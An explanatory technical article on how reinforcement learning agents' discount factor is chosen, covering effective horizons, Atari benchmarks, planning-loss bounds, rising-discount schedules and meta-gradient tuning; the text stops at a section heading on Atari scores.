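# How meta-learning and population-based training choose discount factors in reinforcement learning

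## What a discount factor does and how training can choose it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number, such as points in a video game, and it may come long after the actions that earned it. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. The higher γ is, the more readily the agent gives up a small reward now for a larger one later.

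Engineers usually pick γ by hand and keep it constant. In some systems, a second level of training adjusts γ according to how well the agent does. Training that adjusts how another training process learns is called meta-learning. In one form of it, population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and copies of the better agents, including their settings, replace the worse ones. This resembles natural selection, which has also shaped creatures that must trade early gains against later ones.

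### Rewards, returns and values

An agent acts in discrete steps. At each step it receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), takes an action and gets a reward, which can be zero or negative. The policy is the rule by which it picks actions given what it observes. Play comes in episodes, for instance one game from the first screen to the loss of the last life. In the standard account, which Lintunen and Machado (2026) give in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, the agent learns a policy that maximises its return, meaning the expected discounted sum of its rewards. For any one run of play, the discounted return is

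G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 0 only r₀ remains and the agent is fully myopic. At γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes.

Part of the reason for discounting is mathematical. Some tasks never end, and an endless sum of rewards can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with bounded rewards and a γ below 1, the sum stays finite and the standard methods for computing it have strong convergence guarantees. This cannot be the whole reason, because *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that practitioners often discount even when every episode is sure to end.

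No agent can see its return in advance, so most learn to estimate it. The value function, or critic, takes a state (the situation the agent is in) and outputs the discounted reward to expect from there on. With such an estimate the agent need not wait for the end of a game to learn from a move. It can add up the rewards of the next n steps and let the estimate stand in for everything after them:

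r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₙ)

Here v(sₙ) is the estimated value of the state the agent reaches after n steps. Bootstrapping means using this estimate in place of later rewards. γ therefore weights both the observed rewards and the estimate.

A value estimate is also specific to one γ. In a game that pays one point at every step forever, each state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and about 33 at γ = 0.97. If γ changes during training, the old estimates become wrong. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) point out this problem in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, and any method for adjusting γ has to deal with it.

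### The effective horizon

Discounting shrinks the weights on later rewards steadily, with no cut-off point. The usual summary of how fast they shrink is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is also the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight, and one 300 steps away has about 5%, so the rule of thumb that rewards beyond the horizon count for little holds better well past the horizon than just beyond it.

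A discount factor can also represent a risk of death. Suppose an agent does not discount, but each step has a 1% chance of ending the game. The game then lasts 100 steps on average, and the agent should rank its options exactly as an agent with γ = 0.99 would in a game without that risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) builds on this equivalence between discounting and the risk of ending. It also cites evidence that humans and animals often discount along a hyperbolic curve, which flattens out at long delays, a shape that a single γ cannot reproduce.

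A small change in γ can change which action is best. For example, suppose an agent must choose between 1 point after 10 steps and 3 points after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the early reward is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and the late reward is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.10, so the agent should wait. At γ = 0.97, the rewards are worth 0.74 and 0.14, so it should take the early one. The best choice switches at a γ of about 0.988.

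Raising γ does not always favour the option with the later payoff. One toy problem in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a fork whose right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². That total peaks at γ = 0.5 and falls to zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. Agents with intermediate values of γ go right, while very short-sighted agents go left because they ignore the 50, and very far-sighted agents go left because the later loss cancels it.

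Converting steps to seconds requires knowing how long a step lasts. Much of the research on choosing γ uses Atari 2600 games, which agents play through software called the Arcade Learning Environment. The games run at 60 frames a second, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) counts 18,000 frames as five minutes of play. Agents repeat each action for a few frames, commonly four or five according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). Repeating each action for four frames gives 15 decisions a second. At that rate, the horizons are as follows.

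| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Atari game time | Worth of 1 point after 10 steps | Worth of 3 points after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | 2.2 seconds | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 seconds | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 13 seconds | 0.95 | 1.82 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11 minutes | 1.00 | 2.97 |

Nearly equal values of γ can therefore have very different effects. Going from 0.995 to 0.9999 multiplies the horizon by 50. Comparing horizons between games also requires knowing how long each step lasts. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's Dota team trained with γ = 0.9993 on the team battle game Dota 2. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so the horizon was about three minutes.

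### What an Atari score measures

The main measure of success in the Arcade Learning Environment is an episode's score, the undiscounted sum of its rewards, so a point in the last minute counts as much as a point in the first. Researchers limit the length of episodes. The limit was five minutes in the early experiments and 30 minutes in the work of Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), whose *Agent57* was the first learning system to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of the usual set. At 15 decisions a second, a 30-minute episode has 27,000 steps.

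Raw points do not compare across games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

Random play is then 0% and the human reference player 100%. The range of possible percentages differs widely between games. In *Skiing*, random play scores about −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so the highest possible result is about 108%. In *Breakout*, the human reference is 30.5 points, so a program that scores 864 gets nearly 3,000%. A few games like *Breakout* can dominate an average, so papers tend to report the median over all games or cap each game at 100%. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human reference may understate what people can do.

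A high score is weak evidence that an agent plans far ahead. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can accumulate points by repeatedly collecting the same small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the goal. Other games, such as *Skiing*, do require foresight. *Skiing* gives its whole reward at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to connect a bad result with a gate it missed much earlier. The game belongs to a "challenging set" of ten games that require either difficult exploration or long-term credit assignment. Lintunen and Machado still used that set in 2026.

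### Three horizons that can come apart

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the two levels of training the inner loop and the outer loop. The inner loop is the ordinary learning that changes the agent's policy. The outer loop uses the inner loop's results to find which way of learning works best. The outer score is whatever the outer loop measures and selects for, such as game points or matches won.

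When both loops are running, "the agent's horizon" could mean three things: the effective horizon of the γ that the inner loop uses, the time span that the outer score covers (which might be a whole half-hour game), or how long a delay the agent will accept in practice to get a larger reward.

The inner γ can differ from the span of the outer score because γ is a learning setting, not the goal. Even when the score counts the whole game, the best γ is the one that produces the highest-scoring agent, however much weight it gives to the future. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) demonstrates this most clearly. It separates the learning metric, the discounted sum that the agent maximises, from the performance metric, an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. It then calculates, for small tasks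 with a limit of 12 steps, how well the ideal policy for each γ scores on the performance metric.

In one task the agent must accept a small loss to reach a large reward later, and high values of γ do best. In another, an agent with a low γ collects a small prize first and then a large one, while an agent with a high γ goes to the large prize first, by a route so long that time runs out before it can fetch the small one. In the remaining task, wind blows the agent off course 40% of the time, and it must choose between a risky short path and a safe detour. An intermediate γ does best there. Van Seijen and colleagues compare ideal policies, so these results don't depend on how hard the policies are to learn. The mismatch between the two metrics alone can put the best γ anywhere from 0 to 1.

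Because real agents have to learn, there are further reasons to train them with a different discount factor from the one used to evaluate them. A low γ can make learning faster. An agent that plans with an approximate model can also do better with a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it, a result from earlier work that *POMRL* (2022) builds on. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally score higher on Atari when they maximise discounted reward, even though the benchmark does not discount. Their explanation is that discounting gives agents a reason to score sooner.

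An agent's behaviour can be more or less far-sighted than its γ suggests. An agent with γ = 0.9999 may act short-sightedly because it has not yet learned what its actions lead to. Conversely, Krueger and colleagues gave agents a γ of zero in a game where a sacrifice at one step pays off at the next, and found that adding an outer loop could lead them to make the sacrifice.

The OpenAI team used the effective horizon as a proxy for how far ahead its Dota agent could connect actions with results. When the team resumed training an already skilled agent with longer horizons, the win rate rose with diminishing returns up to the longest horizon tried, 6 to 12 minutes. This is good evidence that a longer horizon helped this agent, but only indirect evidence of how far ahead it could connect actions with results, because win rate does not measure that.

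### Three ways for an outer loop to choose γ

Gradient methods calculate how a small change in γ would have altered the agent's latest update, and how that would have changed the outer score on fresh experience. They then adjust γ slightly in the direction that raises the score. Xu and colleagues compute this score with a fixed outer discount, γ′, of 0.99 or 0.995, which gives it an effective horizon of only 100 or 200 steps.

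An outer loop can choose a discount factor by trying several fixed values and returning more often to those that have recently done well. *Agent57* uses values from 0.99 to 0.9999 and guides the choice by the undiscounted score of each whole game.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which runs many agents with different settings, replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones, and then varies the copies' settings. Each copy inherits the strong agent's neural network as well as its discount factor γ, so selection acts directly on learned behaviour.

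Whether such selection lengthens or shortens horizons is hard to predict by reasoning alone. An outer score that covers a whole half-hour game includes many rewards that an agent with γ = 0.99 barely counts, which should favour higher values of γ wherever waiting for later rewards raises the score. But the outer loop can only compare agents as they are at the time of comparison. It may select a γ that makes an agent competent quickly, even if an agent with a higher γ would have overtaken it later, and Jaderberg and colleagues describe their method as inherently greedy. The result may therefore depend heavily on the selection interval, which is the amount of inner-loop training between two comparisons. The effect on γ may also differ from the effect on behaviour, since an outer loop that copies whole agents can favour behaviour that earns later rewards without raising γ.

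## Why Atari agents can learn better when the discount factor starts low

Early in training, an agent's estimates of rewards a hundred steps away are very unreliable. A high γ gives those estimates more weight, so their errors have more effect on how the agent plays. A lower γ reduces the effect of those errors, though it also gives less weight to some rewards that matter. The errors shrink as the agent gathers experience, so the γ that produces the best play should rise during training. Several research groups have raised γ by hand for this reason. For the same reason, an outer loop could favor a low γ early on, even when its outer score counts the whole game.

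### Planning with a model learned from data

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) works out the trade-off for an agent that plans with a model of its environment. The agent counts how often each next state followed each action, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for the resulting model using a discount factor γ. The researchers then evaluate that policy in the real environment with a fixed discount factor γₑ, which is at least as high as γ. The planning loss is the largest gap at any state between the value of the ideal policy and the value of the agent's policy.

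With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. P is the number of policies that could be the best at this γ when the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

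The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks as n grows but rises with γ, partly because errors about the next state compound over a longer horizon and partly because P rises. At γ = 0, only one policy can be best (barring ties), which is to take the largest immediate reward everywhere, so misjudging the next state cannot lead the agent to a worse policy. At a high γ, almost any policy could be best under some set of transition probabilities. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to overfit by choosing a bad policy that looks good in the estimated model by luck.

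The bound is easier to read in terms of the effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ). Take an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, a largest reward of 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, and for simplicity count all 1,024 possible policies at every γ. The bound then becomes

100 − H + 5.2H²/√n

and gives the following limits on the loss.

| γ | Effective horizon | Limit at n = 10,000 | Limit at n = 100,000 | Limit at n = 1,000,000 |
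|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | **95.2** | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 124.6 | **85.0** | 72.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 521.8 | 165.0 | **52.2** |

The discount factor γ that gives the lowest bound rises from 0.9 to 0.97 and then to 0.99 as the data accumulate. The best horizon under this bound is about √n/10.4, where n is the amount of data, so an agent needs a hundred times as much data to justify a horizon ten times as long.

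These numbers show little more than the direction of the effect. No policy in this example can lose more than 100, so a bound of 522 rules out nothing and a bound of 95.2 rules out very little. The bound is also lowest at a much smaller γ than the one that works best in practice. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 runs of ten steps each. The largest of these data sets has about 25 observations for each state and action, and with that much data the bound is lowest at γ = 0. In the experiment, the γ with the least actual loss averaged between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment, but stayed well below the 0.99 that the researchers used to evaluate the policies.

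Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. In a further test, the agent had an accurate simulator of a large problem but could sample only a limited number of simulated futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and that depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

The group also tried choosing γ automatically, by cross-validation. They divided the data into three parts, planned on two of them with each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policy in a model built from the third, always at γₑ = 0.99. They rotated the parts and kept the γ with the best average score. No fixed γ did best for every amount of data, but cross-validation adapted its choice and came close to the best fixed value for each amount. This procedure is a small outer loop that scores policies with a higher discount factor than most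 of the candidates. However, a model built from very little data contains less randomness than the real environment, which may bias the choice by making a myopic policy look better than it is.

### A low γ as a penalty on large values

Most Atari agents don't build a table of transition probabilities. They learn values by bootstrapping, and there a low γ acts in another way, which Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made exact. After each step, such an agent compares its estimate v(s) for the state it has left with the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state, v(s′), and corrects v(s) by a fraction of the difference. A little algebra turns the difference at a low γ into one at the higher γₑ:

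r + γv(s′) − v(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑv(s′) − v(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)v(s)]

The bracket contains the usual correction at γₑ, with the rewards scaled up slightly, plus a term that pulls v(s) towards zero. A penalty of λv(s)² with λ = (γₑ − γ)/2γ would add exactly this term. Apart from the changes of scale, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore equivalent to keeping 0.99 and adding a penalty with λ = 0.05. Lowering it to 0.5 makes λ about ten times as large.

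Penalties of this kind, called regularisation, are a standard way to reduce overfitting. They shrink large estimates based on a few lucky observations. On this account, a low γ can help an agent for a reason unrelated to when rewards arrive. An engineer could get some of the same benefit by leaving γ unchanged and penalising the critic directly.

Amit and colleagues compared lowering γ with a conventional penalty on the size of the critic's network weights. They used simulated robots that had to learn to move within 200,000 steps or fewer, which is few for such tasks, and scored the final policies by total undiscounted reward over 20 runs for each setting. With the full 200,000 steps, γ around 0.99 did best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 on a simulated four-legged robot. The penalty, tested with γ at 0.999, improved results less than a low γ in some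 cases and more in others. Because the tasks differed so much, Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best γ for each task and amount of data.

A low γ is also a crude form of regularisation. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) proved that an agent that plans with a reduced γ chooses the same policy as one that keeps the original γ but blends every row of its transition table with one common row. It plans as if its actions had more similar consequences than they do in the data. The blend has the same proportions in every row, regardless of how much data the agent has for that row. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds about one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action tried 1,000 times gets about 100 and an action tried 10 times gets about one. This is a flaw because the actions the agent has tried most often get the most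 imaginary observations, though they need them least.

Rathnam and colleagues conclude that a low γ works poorly when the data cover some actions much better than others, and they report better results from adding the same number of imaginary observations everywhere. Amit and colleagues had already found that a low γ helps less when the data are unevenly spread. Game-playing agents are likely to have uneven data because they collect it themselves and keep returning to the situations their current policy leads to. The theory therefore supports starting them with a low γ, but it doesn't establish that a low γ is the best remedy for their lack of data.

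The loss from using a low γ also depends on the environment. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because they ignore the environment's structure. If an agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, even γ = 0 loses nothing. Any environment with finitely many states and actions also has a γ above which the optimal policy stops changing, so raising γ further increases estimation error without giving the agent a better objective. Their own bound accounts for how strongly actions affect the next state and how much states differ in value. Both quantities tend to be smaller when the agent cannot tell some states apart, because it then works with averages over them. They take this as support for shorter horizons under partial observability, provided that a policy based on the agent's limited view still does well in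 the real environment.

### Raising γ step by step on Atari

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea of a rising γ to the test on Atari. They cite Jiang and colleagues, but their main concern was instability. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the discounted reward to follow each possible action. Its training target for an action is

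r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next state)

The network's value estimates contain errors, and choosing the highest one tends to select an action whose value is overestimated. This overestimate enters the training target for the previous state and then spreads to earlier states. If each update added an average error of 1 point, the errors would build up to 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 20 when the discount factor γ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. A low γ limits this buildup while the network is least reliable.

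They also offer an analogy with children, who mostly learn to wait for a larger treat between the ages of three and five. They suggest that following immediate desires may be a better way to develop one's abilities at first.

Their rule changes γ after every 250,000 steps:

new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ)

Each application lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. γ reaches 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 applications, which implies a starting value of about 0.95. The horizon grows from 20 steps to 100, or from 1.3 to 6.7 seconds of play at 15 decisions a second. After 40 applications, it is about 45 steps.

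François-Lavet and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant γ of 0.99, running each five times on each of five games. A run's score is the best average it reached in any periodic evaluation. The table gives the mean score of the five runs, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Game | γ fixed at 0.99 | γ rising to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 7,960 (7,527–8,262) | 13,031 (12,828–13,351) |
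| Seaquest | 4,072 (2,941–4,774) | 6,095 (2,570–11,717) |
| Enduro | 846 (777–950) | 996 (929–1,099) |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 (8,379–9,201) | 9,741 (9,011–10,389) |
| Breakout | 363 (346–374) | 356 (351–362) |

In *Q\*bert*, the worst run with a rising γ beat the best run with a fixed γ by more than 4,500 points. The gains were smaller in *Enduro* and *Beam Rider*, with some overlap between the runs, and there was no real difference in *Breakout*.

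On *Seaquest*, raising γ during training increased the average score by half, but no run scored near that average. Two runs with a rising γ reached 11,717 and 11,030, while the other three ended at 2,570, 2,575 and 2,583, below every run with a fixed γ. The median score fell from 4,280 to 2,583. François-Lavet and colleagues write that the schedule makes learning more robust to the network's random starting weights, but their own results on this game contradict that claim.

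The near-identical scores of the three poor runs suggest that they all got stuck in the same way. The paper's plausible explanation is that errors in an agent's estimates make it try actions it would otherwise avoid, so reducing the errors also reduces exploration. A short-sighted agent may then settle on a mediocre strategy and never reach the parts of the game where it could do better. In one *Seaquest* example, the researchers freed a stuck agent by making it take more random actions. A low starting γ can therefore speed up learning in one run and leave the agent stuck in another, and an average over five runs hides this difference.

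### How much of the gain came from γ

At 20 million steps the agents were still improving, so a higher score at that point may only mean faster learning. Runs of 50 million steps help to separate learning speed from final quality. In these runs, the researchers held γ at 0.99 once it reached that value. They also added a third arm in which the learning rate, the size of each correction to the network, fell as γ rose. The learning rate started at twice its original value and dropped by 2% every 250,000 steps. The researchers reasoned that large corrections do less harm when γ is low, and that small ones keep the network stable when γ is high.

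| Game | Fixed γ, fixed learning rate | Rising γ, fixed learning rate | Rising γ, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Seaquest | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Enduro | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Breakout | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

With the learning rate fixed, the rising schedule's lead on *Q\*bert* shrank from 64% at 20 million steps to 8% at 50 million. On three of the six games, it was slightly behind. The improvement lasted in the third arm, which had the best score on every game and more than doubled the result on *Seaquest*.

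The experiment has no arm with a fixed γ and a falling learning rate, so it's unclear from the scores how much the rising γ contributed. A falling learning rate often helps by itself, and here it ended at less than 4% of the original rate. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs behind the 50-million-step figures. The first two *Enduro* scores, 817 and 929, match those of the first run listed for each setting at 20 million steps, which suggests a single run per setting. Single runs are weak evidence, since the *Seaquest* runs split into good and bad ones.

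François-Lavet and colleagues also kept raising γ past 0.99 on *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*. Scores fell sharply, and the network's value estimates rose far above what the agent could earn. Raising γ therefore helped this agent only up to a horizon of about 100 steps, however much data it had. *Agent57* later used values up to 0.9999 on the same set of games, so the limit came from the learning method rather than the games.

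### OpenAI's longer and longer horizons

Raising γ during training is older than deep learning. Amit and colleagues trace one such schedule to 1997. The best-known later case is OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, whose developers lengthened its horizon in steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* records an increase from 360 to 840 seconds in the original training. The team then trained a second agent, Rerun, on a simpler plan based on what they had learned. They raised its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds and planned to raise it again to 840, but Rerun matched the original agent's skill first.

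At 0.133 seconds a step, these horizons correspond to γ values of 0.99926, 0.99963 and 0.99984. The last matches the value of 1 − 1/6,300 given in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). Dota games last about 40 minutes on average, so the longest horizon, 14 minutes, covers about a third of a game. Training propagated errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The agent therefore had to learn about consequences minutes away largely through the critic's estimates, which are the part of the agent that a high γ makes hardest to learn.

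OpenAI's schedule is weak evidence that starting low is better. The team changed settings when improvement levelled off, and lacked the computing power to test each change separately. Rerun's learning rate also fell tenfold during training, so here too the horizon lengthened as the updates got smaller. The team does not claim that its settings were the best possible, but its choices do show that people watching the agent's progress judged a longer horizon worthwhile once the agent was skilled. Outer loops later made similar adjustments without a hand-set schedule, including in the population that learned simulated soccer.

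### A task that punishes a short horizon

A low γ can also fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to control a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits. At each step the agent sees how many bits are right and sets how many candidate strings the algorithm tries next. It gains reward for each newly correct bit and loses reward for each candidate tried. Mathematicians had already worked out a good policy for this task, so the researchers could compare the agent's policy with it.

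A good policy needs about 67 steps for a 50-bit string and about 150 for a 100-bit string. At the usual γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which covers the shorter task but not the longer one. The researchers suspected that this was why their agents did well on short strings and badly on long ones. They tried five values of γ with an improved version of DQN and did ten training runs for each. The table gives the results for 100 bits. "Search cost" is the number of candidates per bit that the best learned policy needs, and "learning gap" measures how far the agent stayed from the mathematicians' policy over all of training. Lower is better for both.

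| γ | Search cost, plain reward | Learning gap, plain reward | Search cost, shifted reward | Learning gap, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 4.39 | 6.72 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 4.32 | 5.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 2.10 | 5.53 | 3.02 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 0.92 | 5.61 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 0.99 | 5.63 | 4.26 |

With the plain reward, a horizon longer than the task clearly helped. Only the two highest values of γ beat the mathematicians' policy, which has a search cost of 5.83. Those two values also gave the smallest learning gaps, so a high γ did not slow learning by this measure.

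High discount factors made learning unstable when Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look better than tried ones. With this change, learning was smoothest at γ = 0.99. The learning gap was about nine times as large at γ = 0.995 and about twelve times as large at the two highest values. In an endless task, adding a constant b to every reward shifts all values by b/(1 − γ), so subtracting 3 points lowers them by 300 at γ = 0.99 and by 15,000 at γ = 0.9998. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the network cannot cope with such shifts, but in that case the size of its corrections should have exploded, and it did not. They describe a general trade-off in which larger discount factors take the whole task into account but make learning less stable. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a high γ destabilised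 learning when the rewards contained a large constant.

A second learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), did worse. It adjusts the policy according to the returns of sampled runs, and these returns varied far more from run to run without discounting than at γ = 0.99. PPO did not match the mathematicians' policy on strings of 100 bits or more at any value of γ.

The researchers then used an automatic search to choose seven of PPO's settings together, including a γ between 0.8 and 1. The search tried 43 combinations on strings of 100 to 300 bits and scored each by adding its policy's search cost to its learning gap. It selected γ = 0.986, a horizon of 71 steps, which is shorter than the default and less than half the length of the 100-bit task. Training became steadier, and the learning gap on that task fell from 1.16 to 0.80, but the best policy was slightly worse than before,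 with a search cost of 6.62 against 6.40. Five other settings changed along with γ, so the shorter horizon may not be why the policy was worse. But half of the search's score rewarded agents for doing well throughout training, and a search scored that way can favor quicker, steadier progress over a better final policy.

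## Meta-gradients that tune the discount factor on 57 Atari games

An automatic search like the one Nguyen and colleagues ran must train a new agent for every combination of settings it tries. Xu and colleagues instead adjust γ while a single agent learns, by following the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the outer score with respect to γ. This takes little enough computation to run alongside ordinary training, and in 2018 they tested it on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

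### How one update moves γ

The agent is an actor-critic, here a neural network that outputs both a policy and a value estimate. Let θ be the network's weights, π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and v(s) its estimate of the value of s. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. The agent plays a short stretch of the game, 20 steps in the Atari experiments. For each action it computes the bootstrapped return G with the current γ. If G is higher than v(s), the action went better than expected and the update makes it more likely: θ′ = θ + α(G − v(s)) ∇log π(a|s). Here α is the learning rate, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely in state s.

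2. The algorithm scores the updated agent on a different stretch of play. It computes the return G′ of an action a′ in a state s′ with the fixed outer discount γ′. The outer score J′ rises when the weights move in the direction (G′ − v(s′)) ∇log π(a′|s′).

3. The chain rule links the outer score to γ through the update: dJ′/dγ = [(G′ − v(s′)) ∇log π(a′|s′)] · [α (dG/dγ) ∇log π(a|s)]. The dot multiplies the two directions together. The product of the two ∇log π terms is positive when making a more likely in s also makes a′ more likely in s′.

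4. γ moves a small distance in the direction that raises J′.

These formulas leave out the two parts of the inner update that move the critic towards G and add a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. The outer score contains only the policy part.

The term dG/dγ measures how much the return changes when γ does. For the n-step return it is

dG/dγ = r₁ + 2γr₂ + … + (n − 1)γⁿ⁻²rₙ₋₁ + nγⁿ⁻¹v(sₙ)

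The immediate reward drops out, and each later reward counts in proportion to its delay. A higher γ therefore strengthens actions followed by delayed rewards. If the next stretch of play, evaluated with γ′, shows that these actions should be strengthened, γ increases.

Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice between 1 point after 10 steps and 3 points after 100 steps. It picks each option half the time, sees the full outcome and has γ = 0.97. Raising γ by 0.001 adds about 0.015 to the discounted value of the late reward and 0.008 to that of the early one, so it shifts the average update towards waiting. If the designers set γ′ to 0.99 in the outer score, waiting has the higher outer score (1.10 against 0.90), and the meta-gradient raises γ. If they set γ′ to 0.97, the early reward has the higher outer score, and the same calculation lowers γ.

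The starting value of γ can also matter in this example, because a gradient only measures the effect of small changes. At γ = 0.95, the late reward is worth so little that raising γ by 0.001 adds only 0.002 to its value, compared with 0.006 for the early reward. A small increase therefore shifts the update towards the early reward. With γ′ = 0.99, the meta-gradient lowers γ as a result, although a much higher γ would lead the agent to wait. The direction reverses at about γ = 0.963.

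### The trace, the logistic form and γ as an input

The weights at the start of an update are themselves the product of earlier updates, which also used γ. To account for this, Xu and colleagues define a running trace z, which replaces the effect of the latest update alone:

z′ = μz + ∂f/∂γ

Here f is the latest change to the weights, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the older influence to keep. In all the Atari experiments μ is 0, so the selection interval is a single update and only the immediate effect of γ counts. If a low γ makes the agent learn faster over the next million steps, the calculation does not include that benefit.

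A reviewer of the paper by Xu and colleagues argued that μ = 0 is not an approximation. The agent's current weights cannot be altered by changing γ now, so the immediate effect of changing γ gives the exact direction for improving the next update. On this view, a positive μ merely adds momentum. The argument is right if the aim is to improve the next update, but designers want the agent to play well at the end of training, and the two aims can conflict.

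The algorithm does not change γ directly. It changes a number x and computes γ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, which keeps γ strictly between 0 and 1. The effective horizon then has a simple form:

1/(1 − γ) = 1 + eˣ

Adding 0.7 to x roughly doubles any long horizon, whether from 50 steps to 100 or from 100 to 200, whereas equal increases in γ would lengthen it by very different factors. The optimiser changes x by roughly 0.001 per update, so doubling the horizon takes about 700 updates in a consistent direction. An Atari run has about 78,000 updates if each action lasts four frames, which is more than enough for the meta-gradient to change γ substantially.

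Xu and colleagues feed γ to the network as an extra input so that the value estimates don't go out of date as γ changes. The network converts γ into 16 numbers and combines them with its representation of the game, so it can learn a different policy and different values for each γ. The reviewer pointed out that the network can also supply value estimates at both γ, which the agent trains with, and γ′, which the outer score uses.

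### A chain of signal and noise

To show that the method can find sensible discount factors, Xu and colleagues built a chain of ten steps in which the agent makes no choices and only predicts its total reward. Signal steps, which always give a reward of 0.1, alternate with noise steps, whose reward is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each state has its own γ, which multiplies all rewards from that state on. The outer score is the squared error between the predictions and the undiscounted return (γ′ = 1).

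The true value of the first state is 0.5, the sum of the five signal rewards. An undiscounted return from that state is correct on average, but its five noise rewards give it a variance of 5. If γ is near 0 in the noise states, the return stops before the first noise reward and is always 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Leaving bootstrapping aside, the average of N undiscounted returns has an expected squared error of 5/N, so the shortened return gives the better prediction until the agent has made about 31 runs through the chain.

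The meta-gradient found this pattern: averaged over ten training runs, γ rose in states followed by a signal and fell in states followed by noise. The reviewer objected that a γ near 0 in the first noise state also cuts off every later signal, so the value estimate for the first state can never match its true long-term value. The arithmetic confirms this, and the method's choice of γ is a compromise between that error and the noise.

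The method lowered γ in half of the states even though the outer score used no discounting (γ′ = 1), so the learned γ does not always match γ′. But the chain is an extreme case, with noise ten times as large as the signal and a separate γ for each state. In preliminary Atari tests, separate discount factors brought no significant benefit, and the main experiments use a single γ for each game, which changes during training.

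### Scores on the 57 games

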